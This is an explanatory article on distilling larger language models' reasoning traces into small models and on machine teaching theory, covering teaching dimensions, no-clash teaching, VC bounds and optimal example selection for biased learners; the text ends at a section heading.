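# Machine teaching theory and the reasoning demonstrations small models can learn from

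## How a small model is trained on a larger model's written reasoning

Machine teaching is the mathematical study of how a teacher that already knows the right answer, and something about the learner, should choose which examples to show. Most learning theory instead takes the examples as given and studies what a learner can infer from them. One of the basic quantities in machine teaching, the teaching dimension, is the number of examples required in the hardest case. Since about 2022, the problem of choosing examples has had a practical counterpart in artificial intelligence, where developers train small language models on worked solutions written by larger ones. In this procedure, called distillation, the larger model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. A demonstration consists of a question together with the teacher's reasoning and final answer. The reasoning is called a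 trace, or chain of thought.

Developers choose a teacher because it solves problems well, but its demonstrations are useful only if training on them improves the student. A student sometimes does worse under a much stronger teacher, which researchers call a capacity gap. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) paired eleven teachers with five students and found this gap for some of the students.

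### Tokens and probabilities

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary often has more than a hundred thousand entries. To write, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. In sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training changes. A "3B" model has three billion parameters.

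### One problem through the pipeline

*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on the method, illustrates it with a problem about tennis balls. Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now?

First the teacher writes a solution. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, only the question and a cue to think step by step. In a good trace for Roger's problem, he starts with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Because sampling gives a different text each time, the teacher can write several traces for one question. On one set of arithmetic problems, Ho and colleagues' 6.7B student got 33% right after training on one trace per question and 53% with up to 64.

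The developer then discards any demonstration in which the teacher's final answer differs from the known one. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Magister and colleagues kept 5,337 of 6,725 training questions. This filter is simple to apply but crude, because it checks only the final answer. A trace that claimed 2 + 3 = 6 and went on to 5 + 6 = 11 would pass if the correct answer were 11. Ho and colleagues warn of this problem and consider it a particular danger with multiple-choice questions, where a bad argument has a fair chance of reaching the right option.

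Showing the teacher the answer before it writes its reasoning reduces the number of questions lost. When Magister and colleagues did this, their teacher's success rate on GSM8K rose from 60% to 79%. They looked at some of the changed traces and judged that most of the benefit came from real repairs to the reasoning. Newer evidence counts against the practice, at least for harder problems. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), training on traces from a teacher that had not seen the answer led to a score of 92.6% on 262 hard competition problems, compared with 72.5% when the teacher had seen it. Traces from the teacher that had seen the answer tended to state it earlier, but a filter that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish the two kinds of trace.

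The last step is supervised fine-tuning on the examples that remain after filtering. The student learns to predict the trace and answer from the question. Magister and colleagues' largest student, the 11B-parameter T5 XXL, solved 8% of GSM8K problems after training on final answers alone and 22% after training on the teacher's traces.

Developers now run the same pipeline at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, for two to three passes over 800,000 samples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek got better small models this way than by directly applying to them the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that had produced the teacher.

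### The fine-tuning loss

Training needs a number to push down. For supervised fine-tuning it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *D* is the filtered set of demonstrations, *x* is a question, and *y* is the teacher's text, including both the trace and the answer. The token at position *t* is written $y_t$, all the teacher's tokens before it are $y_{<t}$, and $p_S$ is the student's probability. The formula adds a penalty for each token in the teacher's text, and the penalty is larger when the student gave that token a lower probability. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total.

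During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but during a test it must predict from its own, including any mistakes. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that solutions which go off course quickly become unrecoverable. The sum in the formula also weights every token equally. In a trace of three thousand tokens, the final answer may account for two or three terms, while the rest go to intermediate results, connecting words and habits of phrasing. No term in the loss measures whether the student solves more problems. Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's text, and the developer hopes that this also improves its problem-solving.

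### Surprisal and rank

Each term of the loss has a name of its own. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives it, so the loss is the total surprisal of the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues set it beside a second measure, the token's rank in the student's list of candidates:

$$\mathrm{Surprisal}(y_t) = -\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$$\mathrm{Rank}(y_t) = 1 + \text{the number of tokens with strictly higher probability}$$

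In Roger's problem, the teacher writes that Roger started with 5 balls, then opens the next sentence with the token "2", for the two cans. The student's probabilities in this example are invented. It gives 0.55 to "He", 0.20 to "Then", 0.10 to "2" and less to every other token, so "2" has a surprisal of −ln 0.10, about 2.3, and a rank of 3. Later, after "5 + 6 =", the student gives 0.90 to "11", which has a surprisal of about 0.11 and a rank of 1.

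Surprisal also determines how strongly a token affects the student during training. The student gives each candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is −(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. The slope's magnitude is therefore 0.1 for "11" and 0.9 for "2". Tokens that the student already expects have almost no effect on it, while unexpected tokens have a large effect whether they carry a step of the argument or a quirk of the teacher's style.

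Both measures are needed because they can disagree. A token with probability 0.10 always has surprisal 2.3, but its rank can be anything from 1 to 9, depending on how the student spreads the other 0.90. If a token has high surprisal but a low rank number, the student would not usually write it, but it is still among the student's most likely choices.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

The loss above uses one fact per position, namely which token the teacher wrote. The teacher had computed a whole distribution there. It may have put 0.5 on "2" and 0.3 on "He", and the written text preserves only the outcome of the draw. An older form of distillation trains the student on the distribution itself, replacing each term of the loss with

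$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and both probabilities are for the same position. The student then gets the information that "He" would have been a reasonable opening too.

Training on the larger model's full probabilities gives the small model more information, but most work on reasoning uses sampled text. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. Companies with proprietary models often do not release the probabilities, and models from different families split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities cover different sets of tokens. They add that analyses of the capacity gap for full-probability training do not simply carry over to sampled text.

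### What the student was before

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of general text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and answer questions. Distillation experiments use both kinds as students. Yang and colleagues' five students were all base models, as were five of DeepSeek's six. The main experiments in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used ten instruction-tuned students.

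Whether the student is instruction-tuned affects what a result means. An instruction-tuned student may already solve many of the test questions, so training can lower its score, and a comparison of two teachers can end up measuring which one lowered it less. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore insist on reporting the pre-distillation baseline, the student's score before it has trained on any demonstration.

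### Short and long traces

Li and colleagues show two solutions to the problem of finding the sum of the positive odd divisors of 60. The short one factorizes 60, leaves out the factors of 2, lists the divisors of 15 (1, 3, 5 and 15) and adds them to get 24. The long one lists all twelve divisors of 60, removes the even ones and adds the rest to get 24. It then continues with "Alternatively", computes (1 + 3)(1 + 5) = 24 from the prime factors, and ends by stating that the results match.

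Both solutions are correct, but the long one includes kinds of steps that the short one lacks. In a long trace, the model tries more than one approach, which Li and colleagues call branching, and returns to an earlier point when an approach fails, which is backtracking. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" often mark these shifts. Models like DeepSeek-R1 acquired this style through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes distilling such long traces into small models as the main approach today.

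Students readily copy the style. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, the average response was about 576 tokens after training on short traces and 3,385 after training on long ones. They also show a 3B student, trained on long traces, solving for the highest point of a circle. It gets the right answer, 49, then repeats the derivation before giving its final answer. Some students never stop repeating themselves. It is hard to tell from the output whether such a student has learned to check its work or only to write at length, because Kim and colleagues found that length and reflective words rise and fall together.

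### The tests, and how precise they are

Nearly all of this research measures students on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Four sources of problems recur.

GSM8K, the easiest, contains about 8,500 school-level word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had people write, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues' *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A computer science doctoral student who did not like mathematics got 40% on a sample of it. The best language model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 6.9%, while Li and colleagues' two 3B students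 scored 51% and 61% after training on short traces. Many papers test on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems.

The other two are real examinations from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The AMC 12 has 25 multiple-choice questions, according to MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025). Researchers commonly use a set of 40 problems from the 2023 exams, but some use a different set of 83, *AIMO Validation AMC*, so two "AMC" scores may not be comparable. The AIME is much harder. It has 15 questions, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. MAA offers two versions a year, so "AIME 2024" means 30 questions.

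With so few questions, scores are imprecise. The last column of the table below gives the standard error of a 50% score, assuming the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones.

| Test | Questions | Value of one question (points) | Standard error at 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
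| MATH, full test | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

Sampling also adds noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models twenty times each, changing only the random seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME and AMC. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing on only thirty questions.

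This matters when a paper reports an average over several tests. One of Li and colleagues' students scored 3.3% on AIME after training on long traces and 10% after training on short ones, a difference of two questions. Their average gives AIME the same weight as GSM8K, so those two questions account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points by which short traces beat long ones for that student.

Test scores can also reflect memorization. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory but fail on tests that appeared after their training. It also notes that even a random training signal can raise the score of Alibaba's Qwen models. Four of the five students in Yang and colleagues' study were Qwen models, as were six of the ten in Li and colleagues' study.

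## Theory: how few examples a helpful teacher needs

Measurements on real students are noisy. The mathematical theory of teaching avoids this noise by replacing the student with an idealized learner whose conclusion follows exactly from the examples it receives, so researchers can prove how many examples a teacher needs. The definitions of these learners matter as much as the results, because the proofs hold only for learners that fit the definitions, and no neural network fits them closely.

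### Consistent learners and teaching sets

In this theory, a domain is a set of objects, such as emails or points on a line. A concept is a rule that gives every object a label of 1 or 0, such as spam or not spam. A concept class is a list of all the rules that could be the right one. The teacher and learner both have the list, but only the teacher knows which rule is the target. An example is one object with its correct label.

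A consistent learner crosses off every concept that disagrees with an example and keeps all the others. A teaching set for a concept is a set of examples after which only that concept remains. Shinohara and Miyano in 1991, and Goldman and Kearns in 1995, built the teaching dimension on this idea. For a concept *c* in a class $\mathcal{C}$,

$$\mathrm{TD}(c,\mathcal{C}) = \text{the size of the smallest teaching set for } c$$

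$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}}\ \mathrm{TD}(c,\mathcal{C})$$

The teacher chooses the best examples for each concept, and the teaching dimension is the cost of whichever concept needs the most.

### A threshold on a hundred points

Suppose each of the points 1 to 100 has label 1 if it is at or above some cut-off, and label 0 otherwise. There are 101 such rules, including one whose cut-off is above 100. If the cut-off is 47, the teacher shows that 46 has label 0 and 47 has label 1. The first example eliminates every cut-off up to 46 and the second eliminates every cut-off from 48 upwards, which leaves only the target. A cut-off at either end of the line needs just one example and every other cut-off needs two, so the teaching dimension is 2, and it would still be 2 with a million points.

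A learner that has no teacher but can ask for the label of any point can use binary search. Each question halves the number of remaining rules, so 101 rules take up to seven questions, and a million points would take twenty.

Random examples are much less efficient. To identify the rule exactly, the learner has to draw both 46 and 47. With repeats allowed, this takes 150 draws on average, 50 to get one of them and another 100 to get the other. A learner that tolerates some errors needs fewer, but after 20 random draws it still cannot work out the labels of eight or nine points around the cut-off, on average.

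### When one concept is expensive

The teaching dimension can also be large for a class that looks trivial. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) gives a standard example. On the same 100 points, the class has one rule for each point, which labels only that point 1, and one more rule, the empty set, which labels every point 0.

A teacher can identify any single-point rule with one example, the point itself with label 1. The empty set takes all 100 points, because every example of it has label 0 and rules out only one single-point rule. After 99 examples, one such rule still fits. With *n* points, the empty set alone raises the teaching dimension to *n*, the largest possible value, but the average over the 101 rules is just under two examples.

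Zilles and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2011, the recursive teaching dimension. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a procedure. Each round removes the concepts with the smallest teaching sets from the class, then recomputes the teaching sets of the remaining concepts, which now have to be distinguished from fewer others. The rounds continue until the class is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest teaching-set size at which any concept was removed.

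For the class of single points, the first round removes all 100 single-point rules, each of which needs one example. The empty set is then the only rule left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1.

The saving comes from what the learner assumes about the teacher. The learner expects a teacher with a single point in mind to show it, so if the teacher shows no examples, the learner infers the empty set. People often reason this way. If a diner asks which dishes contain nuts and the waiter names none, the diner concludes that none do. A similar assumption reduces the number of examples needed for the threshold class from two to one. If the learner expects the teacher to show the lowest point with label 1, then "47 has label 1" is enough, because the learner chooses the highest cut-off that fits the example.

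### Private codes

Once the learner can rely on a convention, the convention could identify the concept by itself. In a scheme Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe, teacher and learner number the points and the concepts, and the teacher shows point *i* to mean concept *i*. If there are at least as many points as concepts, each concept needs only one example, however complicated the class. But the learner learns nothing from the example itself, because the point is only a code number. Researchers call this kind of arrangement collusion.

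In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed a test that rules out private codes, and most later work has adopted it. The teacher's labels must be true, and a learner that has reached the right concept must keep that concept when it sees more true examples. Suppose that, in the class of single points, point 12 is the code for "only 80" and point 30 is the code for "only 5". To convey "only 80", the teacher shows that 12 has label 0. If the learner then sees that 30 has label 0, which is also true, it has seen the codes for two rules. Both rules fit all the examples, so the learner has no way to choose between them.

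The no-clash condition of Kirkpatrick and colleagues expresses the same requirement as a property of the teaching sets. Two concepts clash if each fits the other's teaching set. If *T*(*c*) is the teaching set for *c*, then for every pair of distinct concepts *c* and *c′*, *T*(*c*) and *T*(*c′*) together must include at least one example on which *c* and *c′* differ. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest possible size of the largest teaching set under this condition.

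They prove that the condition is equivalent to passing Goldman and Mathias's test. If two concepts *c* and *c′* clash, both fit the combined set of their teaching examples. The learner must answer *c*, because the combined set extends *T*(*c*) with examples that are true of *c*, but by the same reasoning it must also answer *c′*, which is impossible. If no two concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits all the examples and whose whole teaching set is among them. At most one concept can qualify, so extra true examples never change the answer. Therefore, no teaching method that passes the test can have a smaller worst case.

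No-clash teaching can need fewer examples than ordinary or recursive teaching. Suppose four points lie on a circle and the class contains the four pairs of neighbors, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. Any one example fits two of the pairs, so the ordinary and recursive teaching dimensions are both 2. A no-clash teacher needs only one example, the starting point of the pair. Point 1 fits both {1, 2} and {4, 1}, but for {4, 1} the teacher would have shown point 4, which does not fit {1, 2}.

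The condition excludes codes that break down when more facts arrive, but it still lets the teacher and learner agree on a code beforehand. Take two points, *a* and *b*, and the class of all four ways to label them 0 or 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give a no-clash scheme with one example per concept: "*a* is 0" stands for the concept containing neither point, "*b* is 0" for *a* alone, "*b* is 1" for *b* alone, and "*a* is 1" for both. A learner told only that *a* is 0 concludes that *b* is 0 too, entirely because of the agreed scheme. Whether this counts as teaching is partly a matter of taste, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues concede that collusion has no general definition.

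With *m* points and all possible labelings, the same trick halves the number of examples, to *m*/2 rounded up. No scheme can do better. If two concepts differ on only one point, at least one of their teaching sets must include that point, or they would clash. Each concept differs from *m* others in this way, so the average teaching set must contain at least *m*/2 examples.

### How teaching relates to VC dimension

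The VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a matching concept for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension, *d*, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, because no cut-off gives label 1 to the lower point and label 0 to the higher one. The number of random examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of ε is roughly proportional to *d*/ε.

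The number of examples a teacher needs, as measured by the ordinary teaching dimension, can be much larger or much smaller than *d*. The class of single points has VC dimension 1 and teaching dimension 100. The reverse happens in a class built from all 1,024 labelings of ten points by adding 1,024 new points, one for each labeling. Each concept labels its own new point 1 and the other new points 0. The VC dimension is 10, but the teacher can identify any concept with one example, the concept's own new point.

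| Concept class | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Recursive | No-clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 100 points | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single points and the empty set, 100 points | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighboring pairs on a circle of 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All labelings of 10 points | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Warmuth's class | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The last row is a class that the computer scientist Manfred Warmuth found. Its ten concepts are the five pairs of neighbors among five points on a circle, and the same five pairs with the opposite point added. At least two concepts fit any two examples, so even the concept that is easiest to teach needs three. This is the smallest class whose recursive teaching dimension exceeds its VC dimension.

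Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most a constant times the VC dimension *d*. The answer would be yes if every class contained at least one concept with a teaching set of at most that size, because removing concepts never raises the VC dimension and the same bound would therefore apply in each round of the recursion.

There is an easy bound that ignores *d* altogether. Choose a point on which the remaining concepts disagree, and keep the concepts on the smaller side. At least half of them go each time, so some concept has a teaching set of at most $\log_2|\mathcal{C}|$ examples, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of concepts. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) improved on this for classes with small *d*, with a bound that grows only with the logarithm of that logarithm but is exponential in *d*. Chen,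 Cheng and Tang removed the dependence on the size of the class in 2016, which left a bound of order $d\,2^d$. A year later Hu and colleagues proved

$$\mathrm{RTD}(\mathcal{C}) \le 39.3752\,d^2 - 3.6330\,d$$

where RTD is the recursive teaching dimension. Their proof replaces the single point in the halving argument with a batch. Out of all batches of a given size, with all possible labels, they take the one that leaves the fewest concepts. They then show that the surviving concepts produce fewer patterns on small sets of points than the original class could. Repeating this step eventually isolates one concept. The number of steps is proportional to *d*, and so is the size of the largest batches, which gives the square.

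The formula is very loose when *d* is small. For *d* = 2, it gives an upper bound of 150 examples, although Chen, Cheng and Tang had already shown that 6 are enough, and no known class with *d* = 2 needs more than 3. The largest ratio of recursive teaching dimension to VC dimension found by 2017 was 5/3, and finding it took a computer search. Hu and colleagues calculated that a large class drawn at random will almost always have a recursive teaching dimension below its VC dimension. The true bound may well be linear in *d*, but the evidence is mostly that nobody has found a counterexample.

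Their method probably needs a new idea to prove the linear conjecture. In *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) studied a teacher that repeatedly chooses the batch of examples that eliminates the most concepts. For batches of one point, they built a class of rectangles, of VC dimension at most 4, on which this greedy method is no better than halving. With larger batches, up to a small fraction of *d*, the number of examples can still grow with the size of the class. These classes do have small teaching sets, which the greedy choice misses, so the result shows a limit of one method of proof and does not refute the linear conjecture.

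In the related problem of sample compression, one party sees a list of labeled examples and passes on a few of them, perhaps with some extra bits, and another party has to reproduce every label on the list. For a rectangle, at most four positive examples are enough, one for each side. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that on the order of $d^2\log^2 d$ examples, plus a few extra bits, suffice for any class. The previous general bound was exponential in *d*. Cogentic, a multi-agent AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof on its own. The result does not settle the question about teaching, because a compressor must pick from the examples on its list, while a teacher can pick from the whole domain. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues still gave $d^2$ as the bound for the recursive teaching dimension, so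 a linear bound appears to remain open.

The no-clash teaching dimension is never larger than the recursive one, so it is also at most of order $d^2$. A bolder conjecture is that it never exceeds *d*. Any counterexample would need a recursive teaching dimension above *d*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked the classes in the literature that meet this condition and found no counterexample.

Liu and Li (2026) announced a proof in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, but it has a gap. Their teacher works in rounds. In each round it picks a concept, gives *d* labeled points that fit no other remaining concept, where *d* is the VC dimension, and then removes that concept. They assume that such points always exist. In Warmuth's class, *d* is 2, but any two labeled points that fit one concept also fit another, so the procedure cannot start. Teaching in rounds like this is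 recursive teaching, so the argument would also imply that the recursive teaching dimension is at most *d*, which is false for Warmuth's class. The conjectured bound still holds for that class, whose no-clash dimension is 2.

*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) also treats the general question as open, but proves the bound for one family of classes built from planar graphs. A planar graph is a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Each concept in these classes consists of a node and every node directly linked to it. The paper shows that two examples per concept are always enough, whereas the earlier bound was five.

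### What the count leaves out

All of these results measure how many examples the learner needs and ignore how much computation it needs. A consistent learner compares each example with every concept on its list, which is easy with 101 thresholds. A student with three billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has $2^{48{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, too many for any computer to check. Even the halving bound guarantees very little at this scale, since the base-2 logarithm of that number is 48 billion examples. Fine-tuning instead starts from one setting and adjusts it in small steps. A demonstration can contain enough information to identify the right method and still not help a student that cannot extract it.

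The theory also ignores how much work the teacher does to choose examples, and it should not. Khazaliya and Kuske proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether one example per concept is enough, even for planar graphs, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A developer choosing among thousands of long demonstrations for a network faces a far messier version of this problem.

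The theory also assumes that a consistent learner never misapplies an example. Such a learner gains nothing from a second copy of an example, or from one that rules out only concepts it has already discarded. Neural networks learn less reliably from good examples, and real students benefit from redundancy, as Ho and colleagues' student did from having many traces for each question. The theory further assumes that every example is correct. A single wrong label makes a consistent learner discard the right concept for good. Neural networks tolerate bad examples better, and fine-tuned students often train on traces with faulty steps.

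In the theory, the order of the examples doesn't matter, and neither does the learner's prior knowledge, apart from the list of concepts and any convention it shares with the teacher. But many settings of a network's parameters fit the same demonstrations and give different answers to new questions. The network's earlier training, the order of the data and the size of each update all affect which setting it ends up with. Theorists have since studied learners that make mistakes and learners that follow a known training procedure, but the dimensions in this section don't account for either.

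Fine-tuning also lacks the conventions, agreed beforehand between teacher and student, that made the recursive and no-clash figures so small. In the class of single points, the learner drew the right conclusion from receiving no examples, but a student that receives no demonstrations stays as it was, because the fine-tuning loss has no term for what the teacher chose to omit. When a small fine-tuning set works well, the student's earlier training is a more likely reason than any such convention.

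Finally, the count does not depend on how long each example is. This doesn't matter when an example is a point with a label of 0 or 1, since the label can carry at most one bit. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use this to show that, with *n* points to choose from, a no-clash teacher can distinguish at most $2^k\binom{n}{k}$ concepts using *k* examples. For reasoning demonstrations, the "label" is a whole trace. A trace of 3,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take $10^{15{,}000}$ different forms, so the corresponding limit hardly restricts anything. The short and long solutions to the problem about the divisors of 60 would each count as one example, and so would a single demonstration containing ten worked problems.

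## Theory: choosing examples for a learner with known limits

Unlike a consistent learner, most learners start with a bias, adjust in small steps, or misread examples. Theorists can still work out the best examples to show such a learner if they can write down how it draws conclusions from them.

### Teaching as an optimization problem

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, set out the general form. Let *D* be the set of examples, *A* the student's learning procedure, and $\hat\theta$ the model that the student ends up with. The teacher solves

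$$\min_{D}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\hat\theta) + c\cdot\mathrm{Cost}(D)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat\theta = A(D)$$

The risk measures how far the student ends up from the teacher's target, for example by its error rate on a test. The cost can be the number of examples or their total length in tokens, and *c* sets its weight. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the student is a consistent learner, each example has a cost of one, and the student must learn the target exactly.

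The problem has two levels because the student usually solves an optimization problem of its own. In fine-tuning, *A* is the search for parameters that give the demonstrations a low loss. The teacher can change only the data, not the search, and it judges the data by the resulting student. Zhu and colleagues compare this to sending a coded message to a fixed decoder, where the right message depends entirely on how the decoder works.

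For a language model, testing one candidate *D* takes a full training run. Even simple versions of the problem are NP-hard, so exact solutions exist mostly for very simple students. These solutions are still informative because they often look nothing like what an expert would produce by doing the task well.

### A learner that leans toward zero

Suppose a learner has to estimate the average of some quantity, and before the lesson it believes the average is 0. It holds this belief as firmly as if it had already seen one example of 0. After *n* examples, its estimate is

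$$\frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n+1}$$

The true average is 10. If the teacher shows one example of 10, the learner answers 5. With four examples of 10, the answer is 40/5 = 8, and with ninety-nine it is 9.9. A teacher that knows the learner's formula shows a single example of 20, and the learner answers exactly 10.

Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, derived the general rule for a learner that uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the mean of a normal distribution. If the learner starts out expecting $\mu_0$ and the true mean is $\mu^*$, the *n* examples should add up to

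$$n\mu^* + k(\mu^* - \mu_0)$$

where *k* is the number of examples that the starting belief is worth. Typical examples would add up to the first term alone. The second term pushes away from the starting belief by just enough to cancel it. With *k* = 1 and $\mu_0$ = 0, a single example has to be 10 + 10. If each example has a cost and the learner is stubborn enough, Zhu's best lesson is no lesson at all.

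In Zhu's setting, showing 20 to teach a mean of 10 is unrepresentative but not false, because individual values scatter around the mean and 20 could occur. In other settings, the teacher would have to give a false example. Zhu and colleagues describe a student that fits a line through the origin by ridge regression, a method that shrinks the slope toward zero. From one example (*x*, *y*), it computes the slope as *xy*/(*x*² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. To teach a slope of 1 with *x* = 1 and λ = 1, the teacher must give the label 2, although the point on the true line has the label 1. A developer who keeps only demonstrations with correct final answers rules out false answers like this one, but not necessarily false steps in the reasoning.

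A teacher that shows only true examples can correct a learner's bias by choosing which ones to show. In another of Zhu's cases, the learner has to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 10%, 30% and 60%. It starts out biased the other way, as if it had already seen the outcomes 6, 3 and 1 times. With Zhu's penalty on the number of examples, the best lesson has ten. A representative sample would show the outcomes 1, 3 and 6 times, leaving the learner with estimates of 35%, 30% and 35%. Zhu's algorithm instead shows them 0, 2 and 8 times, which brings the learner closer to the truth, with estimates of 30%, 25% and 45%.

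A learner can also do better with a selected subset than with all the data. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that places a cut-off halfway between the two closest points with opposite labels. Suppose the true cut-off is 0 and the data are −0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.52. From all four points, the learner puts the cut-off at 0.1, midway between −0.1 and 0.3. If a teacher that knows the true cut-off shows it only −0.5 and 0.52, the learner puts the cut-off at 0.01. With *n* random points, the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* when it sees them all, and roughly in proportion to 1/*n*² when the teacher picks the pair most symmetric about the true cut-off.

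### Teaching a learner that copies actions

In behavior cloning, a learner sees what action an expert took in each situation and learns to take the same actions. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a form of behavior cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which demonstrations are sufficient to teach a simple learner of this type.

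The learner describes each available action by a few numbers, called features, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum of features. It keeps every setting of the weights that scores each demonstrated action above all its alternatives. Teaching succeeds if every remaining setting picks the right action in every situation, including those the teacher never demonstrated.

Bharti and colleagues illustrate this with a game. A board has six slots, and each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in their number of edges. The player should take the diamond with the most edges and, if there is a tie, the rightmost of the best ones. Leaving out the empty board, there are 15,624 boards. The learner has two features, the slot number and the number of edges. Two boards are enough to teach the whole rule:

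- On one board, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the teacher takes the one on the right. This is only possible if the weight on slot number is positive.
- On another, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. The teacher takes slot 1, so one extra edge must be worth more than five slots.

No diamond can be more than five slots to the right of another, so any weights that pass both tests follow the rule on every board.

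In general, a demonstration gives one inequality for each action the expert rejected, and most of these inequalities follow from others. If an extra edge is worth more than five slots, it is also worth more than two, so a board that shows only that it is worth more than two adds nothing. Bharti and colleagues prove that a set of demonstrations is sufficient if and only if it supplies every inequality that does not follow from the rest. Geometrically, these inequalities are the extreme rays, or outermost edges, of a cone.

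An expert who just played the game would take a while to supply them. If the diamonds have three, four, five and six edges, only 353 of the 15,624 boards give the inequality about five slots, so a teacher demonstrating random boards would need about 44 demonstrations on average to reach one that does. Nearly all of them would be redundant, even though they would all be correct.

A computer can find the necessary inequalities efficiently. Finding the fewest demonstrations that supply them all is NP-hard, because one demonstration can supply several inequalities and the teacher has to find the best combination. A greedy teacher, which repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities, uses at most roughly the minimum number of demonstrations multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that factor would be about 12. The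 possible saving also depends on the task. In Bharti and colleagues' second test problem, the teacher has to demonstrate about half of all the situations, because each one supplies an inequality that no other situation in that half does.

The guarantee assumes that some setting of the weights produces the target behavior. Suppose the game learner's only feature were the number of edges. No weight could then break a tie, so a board with a tie would eliminate every setting, including those that play correctly on all the other boards. A neural network would instead settle on some compromise, but the theorem gives no information about which one. This gap is serious for small students because a demonstration may well depend on a distinction they cannot make. A network also changes its features during training, unlike the linear learner.

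### Teaching a learner that moves in small steps

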